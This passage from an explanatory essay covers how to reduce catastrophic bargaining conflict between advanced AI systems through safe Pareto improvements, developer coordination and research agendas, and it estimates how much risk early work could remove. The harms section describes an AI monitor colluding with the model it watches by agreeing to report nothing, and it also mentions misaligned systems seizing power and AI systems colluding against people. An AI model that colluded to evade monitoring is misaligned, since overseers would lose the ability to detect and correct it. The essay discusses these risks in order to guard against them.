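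**Compatible systems.** Developers could agree on features that keep their separate systems from clashing. With present methods they probably couldn't install the same bargaining rule directly, but they could agree on:

- what the systems are rewarded for and which opponents they train against
- how human trainers should judge their behaviour in negotiations
- written guidelines for high-stakes bargaining
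- a shared measure of everyone's welfare for the systems to maximise, with agreed penalties for departing from it.

Even the same training procedure can produce incompatible systems, because random differences at the start of training may lead them to learn different rules. Developers would therefore need to test their systems against each other. Torges suggests tournaments between laboratories, or a requirement to test each new system against existing ones in isolation. This requirement would encourage later developers to adapt to the first system, but it might also encourage a race to be first.

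Developers would have little reason to abandon a shared standard, because doing so alone would make conflict more likely for their own systems too. Agreeing on a standard is harder. If one developer visibly chooses first, the others do best to follow, but in a close race each may lock in its choice before seeing the others'. Developers that release new versions repeatedly may also hold out for a while, hoping that their rivals will adapt. Torges considers coordination close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, which may be when that developer could dominate anyway. Coordination would be harder with leads as short as those of recent years.

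Compatibility could also come about by accident. Developers might adjust their systems after early versions interacted badly, or all buy the same negotiation software from another company. Learning from early failures is more likely to work if progress is gradual and the failures are small.

Developers could build a single system together, which would avoid the need for separate systems to bargain with each other. Torges tentatively prefers this, because a merger is harder to back out of than a technical standard and would also reduce the pressure to race. But the partners would have to agree on whose aims the system served, and pooling their resources might speed up AI development. If the joint system became dominant, it would also bring the dangers of a single power that no one can resist.

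A joint system also seems harder to arrange. Separate teams would have to learn to work under one management, and competition law might forbid the merger. European countries built the physics laboratory CERN together because no one country could afford it, and projects such as the International Space Station had similar motives. Torges knows of no case in which separate projects merged to solve a coordination problem of this kind. Parties that need their products to work together usually agree on standards instead. Torges therefore thinks developers may lean towards compatible systems, unless only a few private developers are involved and they take the stakes very seriously.

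Developers should also consider that a greater ability to cooperate could help AI systems collude against people, as Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni acknowledge. This seems a particular concern for compatible systems, because their developers would be deliberately making it easier for them to reach agreements.

**Dividing resources in advance.** States or companies could also agree early on how to share what advanced AI might produce, which would leave their systems less to fight over. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* tentatively rates such deals between major powers as the most promising kind of early agreement, but also the hardest to bring about. It warns that a rash agreement could do great harm and recommends more thought about safeguards and ways to void a deal. Like a commitment between AI systems, an agreement gives little reassurance if it is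 too easy to cancel, but may lock in a mistake if nobody can cancel it.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's programme

In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on how AI companies could make SPIs more likely. Outside participants stressed that the theory needed to be clearer and that researchers should test models for unmistakably bad behaviour. In April the center published a three-part agenda that incorporated this advice.

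**Tests of current models.** The tests for commitments that would rule out SPIs include cases where a user asks for such a commitment. The center also plans to look for models that make a high-stakes decision without using the available time and tools to learn about the alternatives, and for models that overlook an SPI where one would clearly help. A model that turns down an SPI for a good reason does not fail. Other tests measure whether models can recognise an SPI from its definition and whether they are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute.

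The center hopes to share clear failures with safety teams at AI companies and find out whether simple measures, such as giving a model reading material on SPIs, improve its behaviour. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much researchers can learn about later models from today's. If the tests are uninformative, the center will put more effort into the other two parts.

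Researchers will study when agents would choose to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) and which early decisions could prevent them from doing so. They plan to collect possible scenarios in which SPIs are locked out and, if these have enough in common, turn them into a short checklist that developers and AI systems could consult before making commitments. A checklist would do little about a commitment race. It may also be unnecessary if developers and their systems would avoid most mistakes once they knew about SPIs. Adding good explanations to the training data might then be enough.

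The center will use this research to make a case to the technical staff who decide how AI companies train and deploy models. It intends to recommend precautions that need few resources, such as the exception to the rule about changing values, rather than resource-intensive or far-reaching changes to training. This limit seems sensible while the conditions under which SPIs work remain uncertain.

**Preparation for AI-assisted research.** The center wants to be ready to hand AI assistants the questions that seem less urgent or too difficult for now, such as how an AI system's views on decision theory would affect its willingness to use SPIs. Arguments in this field are hard to check quickly, so the center is building a benchmark to find out which tasks it can trust models to do. The tasks include finding places where a document confuses two meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs",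 and repairing faulty theoretical claims. The center plans to keep the benchmark private for now, because training on it might improve models' abstract reasoning in ways that have other, more dangerous uses.

DiGiovanni is not very worried that a misaligned assistant would sabotage this research, because SPIs are meant to benefit every party, including misaligned AI systems. An honest but confused assistant may be the greater danger, since its mistakes could look convincing.

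By the summer of 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk had also produced new writing on the underlying game theory. One of DiGiovanni's posts, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, argues that some common ways of thinking about bargaining problems are confused. Another, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, gives a general account meant to guide attempts to reduce conflict. It treats bargaining as any attempt to settle a dispute over resources, from automated trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects.

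The center has few people to do this work, so it planned a four-week online course for August 2026, partly to find researchers to hire.

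## How much early work could reduce the risk

Whether more people should do this work depends partly on how much risk it could remove. A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

- the chance that several rival powers with advanced AI emerge
- the chance that they then fall into catastrophic conflict by default, meaning without further early work to prevent it
- the share of those conflicts that a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) could avert
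- the share of those avertable conflicts in which early work makes the difference.

Suppose these are 0.5, 0.04, 0.5 and 0.1. The numbers are purely illustrative. The risk of catastrophic conflict is then 0.5 × 0.04 = 2%, and early work removes

0.5 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points. The risk falls from 2% to 1.9%, a reduction of one twentieth. If such a conflict would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, this would save eight million lives on average. Someone who also gives weight to future generations, or to outcomes worse than extinction, would value it more highly.

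The result covers the whole field's work, so one extra researcher would contribute much less. It also leaves out measures other than SPIs, such as training AI systems not to be spiteful.

Each probability should be conditional on the earlier events happening, which can change the answer. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to turn out good or bad at bargaining. Good bargainers have a 1% chance of catastrophic conflict, and early work would make the difference in 2% of the avertable cases. For bad bargainers, the figures are 7% and 18%. The simple averages are 4% and 10%, as before. But seven out of eight conflicts would be between bad bargainers, so the last probability should be 16%, and early work reduces the risk of catastrophic conflict by 0.16 percentage points.

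### Which input matters most

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, so the most important number is the one people disagree about most. The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The ranges are also illustrative.

| Input | Range | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rival powers emerge | 0.25 to 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| They fall into catastrophic conflict by default | 0.004 to 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.5 |
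| An SPI could avert it | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Early work makes the difference | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.3 |

The estimate depends most on the chance of conflict, which can change it by a factor of 50, and next on the chance that early work makes the difference. Early work reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.0001 percentage points if all four numbers are at their lowest, and by more than 4 percentage points if they are all at their highest.

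Data on the gaps between today's developers provide some evidence about whether rival powers will emerge, but nobody has yet seen a conflict between powerful AI systems. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) points out that any probability of an AI catastrophe rests on little empirical evidence, and recommends also using other ways to handle the uncertainty.

A funder could ask how high a number would have to be to justify the work. Suppose they would fund it only if it removed at least 0.01 points of risk. If they accept the first three illustrative numbers, early work would have to make the difference in at least 1% of avertable conflicts. It may be easier to judge whether 1% is too optimistic than to choose a best guess.

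### Published estimates

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the chance of catastrophic conflict between AI systems, or of how much early work could reduce it. In its 2022 series, the Center on Long-Term Risk assumes without argument that the expected losses are large enough to be worth thinking about. The research agenda on SPIs gives no probabilities either.

The closest figure comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021), which was sent to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the chance that it had happened in each of five ways. One of these was a war between humans that would not have become a catastrophe without developments in AI. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%. If the total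 risk of existential catastrophe from AI is 10%, this would make the risk from war a little over 1%.

The survey's war scenario covered only wars that people wage deliberately. There was no option for a war that AI systems started themselves, so respondents who worried about this may have counted it under "other scenarios", which had a median of 20%. The respondents were also very unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more.

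In a 2023 comment on the survey, Maxime Riché calculated from its results that work on cooperation would be only about half as important as work on the hard version of the alignment problem. Sam Clarke doubted that the survey could support this conclusion, because the scenarios overlap and the same work may reduce several risks. Riché replied that uncertainty about the scenarios is also a reason to spread effort among them. His reply seems right, but his calculation measures the size of each problem, not how much progress anyone could make on it.

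A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), includes a category that sounds closer, "multi-agent risks". In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk for the study. On average, they gave every kind more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. But multi-agent risks also include collusion and cascading failures, according to the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A catastrophe could also mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far from existential. For both reasons, the 5% doesn't help to set the second number in the estimate.

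Forecasts of the total risk from AI provide a rough check on the 2% figure. Domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3% (cited by Saeri and colleagues). Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 0.38%. A 2% risk from conflict alone would be two thirds of the experts' total and more than five times the superforecasters'. Existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, but someone who trusts these forecasts should probably use a number lower than 2%. If conflict accounted for a tenth of the experts' 3%, early work would reduce the risk by 0.015 percentage points instead of 0.1.

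### Whether AI systems would solve the problem themselves

The main objection to early work is that advanced AI systems will learn to avoid ruinous conflict without help. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe calls a general version of this view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". The hypothesis is that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI.

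SPIs are a favourable case for this hypothesis because they are meant to benefit every party, whatever its goals. The basic ideas are already public, so future systems will probably have read about them. Even DiGiovanni, who argues for early work, thinks AI systems will probably use SPIs by default.

This could greatly shrink the benefit. Suppose the 4% were instead the chance of catastrophic conflict if rival powers never used SPIs. The total risk would again be 2%, and SPIs could avert half of it, or 1 percentage point. If the systems used SPIs unprompted in 80% of the cases where SPIs could avert conflict, the risk would fall to 1.2% without any early work, leaving early work only 0.2 points to remove. If early work made the difference in a tenth of the remaining cases, it would remove 0.02 points, a fifth of the original estimate. It would have to make the difference in half of them to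 remove the original 0.1 points.

A reader who makes this adjustment should make it only once. If AI systems use SPIs unprompted, conflict is less likely by default, and SPIs could avert fewer of the conflicts that remain. This is not a further reason to lower the chance that early work would succeed in the conflicts SPIs could still avert.

The simplest reply is that AI systems may lock themselves out of better options before they become superintelligent. A superintelligence could understand why its predecessor's commitment was a mistake and still be unable to undo it.

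Skills may also develop unevenly. DiGiovanni doubts that general progress in AI will necessarily bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. A system can be excellent at planning, science or ordinary teamwork without being good at commitment races, where thinking longer can be a disadvantage. Practice would normally correct such a weakness, but systems cannot learn by trial and error from wars that end civilisation. They might practise in simulations instead, if developers thought to include the right situations.

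A less obvious problem is that experience may not correct an agent's attitudes to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. DiGiovanni cites Cooper and colleagues for this claim. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact copy, for example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, an agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect, because defecting earns it more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose will cooperate, and each will get 3. The defector may notice that cooperators do better but still see no mistake in its own decision, because its copy defected and cooperating would have earned it 0 instead of 1. Each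 agent judges the result by the rule it used to choose, so each concludes that it chose correctly.

Similar attitudes might influence whether a system sees any reason to offer a rival a fallback. If so, the attitudes of early systems, or of the people who train them, could shape what their successors do even if nobody locks anything in. Researchers do not know which attitudes favour SPIs, so for now this is more a reason for caution than a plan of action.

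The objection is therefore stronger against theoretical work that can wait than against efforts to identify the few decisions that cannot.

### Whether cooperation would carry over to superintelligence

Making today's systems good at cooperating would help prevent an existential catastrophe only if the success carried over to far more powerful systems.

Some early work may carry over to later models, because developers reuse methods, data and tests from one model to the next and can use existing models to help train new ones. Early training might also shape a system's basic preferences before it understands enough to fake them. Other results of early work would exist outside any model. For example, a company that had written an exception for surrogate goals into its rules could keep the exception when it replaced the model.

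A weak system has reasons to cooperate that a powerful one may lack. A model that cannot coerce anyone gains little by trying, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could take what it wanted. Competition might also erode cooperation if developers keep whichever systems win the most for their customers. Even if a trait has a 90% chance of surviving each change of model, its chance of surviving ten changes is about 35%.

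The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that research on cooperative AI aims to make agents better at cooperating given the preferences they already have, not to make them care about others. A superintelligence that reconsidered its habits might abandon kindness, since kindness can require sacrifice. A well-designed safe Pareto improvement (SPI) should require none, so even a selfish system would have reason to keep using one.

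But a superintelligence would also be more likely to discover such a method by itself, so the lessons most likely to last may be the ones that made the least difference. Attitudes to decision theory could be an exception, since they might persist and be hard to correct. Otherwise, early success would matter most before superintelligence, when less capable systems could already make commitments that bind their successors.

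### How the work could do harm

Early work could also make a catastrophe more likely, and a small increase would cancel the benefit. In the original estimate, raising the chance of conflict between rival powers from 4% to about 4.2% would be enough.

Hammond and colleagues note that a growing number of proposals for building safer AI rely on several systems, and they list collusion as a threat to those that set one system against another. For example, a developer might use one model to monitor another for signs of sabotage. If the two models could make binding promises to each other, the monitor might agree to report nothing in return for a share of whatever the other gained.

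Fear of conflict can protect people. Two misaligned systems might each hold back from seizing power because doing so could start a ruinous war with the other. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) that made the contest less destructive would weaken this restraint, and people could lose everything in a takeover that did the systems little damage.

SPIs probably add less to these dangers than the tools they depend on, which would let AI systems make binding promises and inspect each other's code. Those tools would help with almost any conspiracy, whereas an SPI changes what happens when bargaining fails. Explaining SPIs to developers therefore seems safer than speeding up work on the tools.

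Moral hazard could wipe out the benefit of a fallback if having one encourages bolder demands, which make bargaining fail more often. If the fallback works in half of the cases where bargaining fails, its benefit disappears once failures become twice as common. If it works in nine cases out of ten, failures would have to become ten times as common. The most dangerous fallback is therefore one that people trust more than they should. The same hazard applies to governments, since leaders who expected their AI systems to settle any dispute harmlessly might be less careful to avoid one.

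DiGiovanni's conditions on participation would limit demands but would not stop leaders from starting more disputes.

**Spreading threats.** It is hard to explain why AI systems need protection from threats without explaining why threats work. Language models learn from published text, so a discussion of how to pressure a system that cares about people could reach systems that might use it. They would probably learn little from the general idea, because history and fiction are full of extortion. A detailed account of which threats would work best against an aligned system would be more dangerous, and researchers can describe the remedies without one. Developers who add explanations of SPIs to their training data would have reason to choose texts with little detail about the threats themselves.

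### Whether alignment should come first

Many researchers would put the same effort into alignment. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If he is right, most people's future depends on alignment whether or not AI systems ever fight each other.

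The benefit of preventing conflict also depends on alignment. If misaligned systems would have pushed humanity aside anyway, averting a war between them may save nobody. If this is true of half the conflicts that early work would avert, the benefit falls from 0.1 points to 0.05. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that preventing conflict could still be worthwhile if alignment failed, because it could reduce the chance of outcomes worse than extinction. For someone who does not give such outcomes special weight, work on conflict is worth most if alignment succeeds.

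However, a larger problem is not always the better one to work on. Suppose misalignment poses a 10% risk, and a few newcomers could remove 0.1 percentage points of risk by working on conflict. To do as much good in alignment, they would have to remove a hundredth of the risk there. That might be hard in a field that already has many more researchers, but 0.1 points is a twentieth of the risk from conflict, and removing that much might be hard too. The comparison depends on what the next few people could achieve in each field, which nobody has measured.

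The two kinds of work also compete less than this suggests. DiGiovanni lists Christiano among the people who gave significant input to the agenda on SPIs, though this does not mean that Christiano fully endorses it. The easiest precautions, such as an exception for surrogate goals, would take little effort away from alignment. Large research programmes and major changes to training are harder to justify on these grounds, because they would need many of the people who work on alignment.
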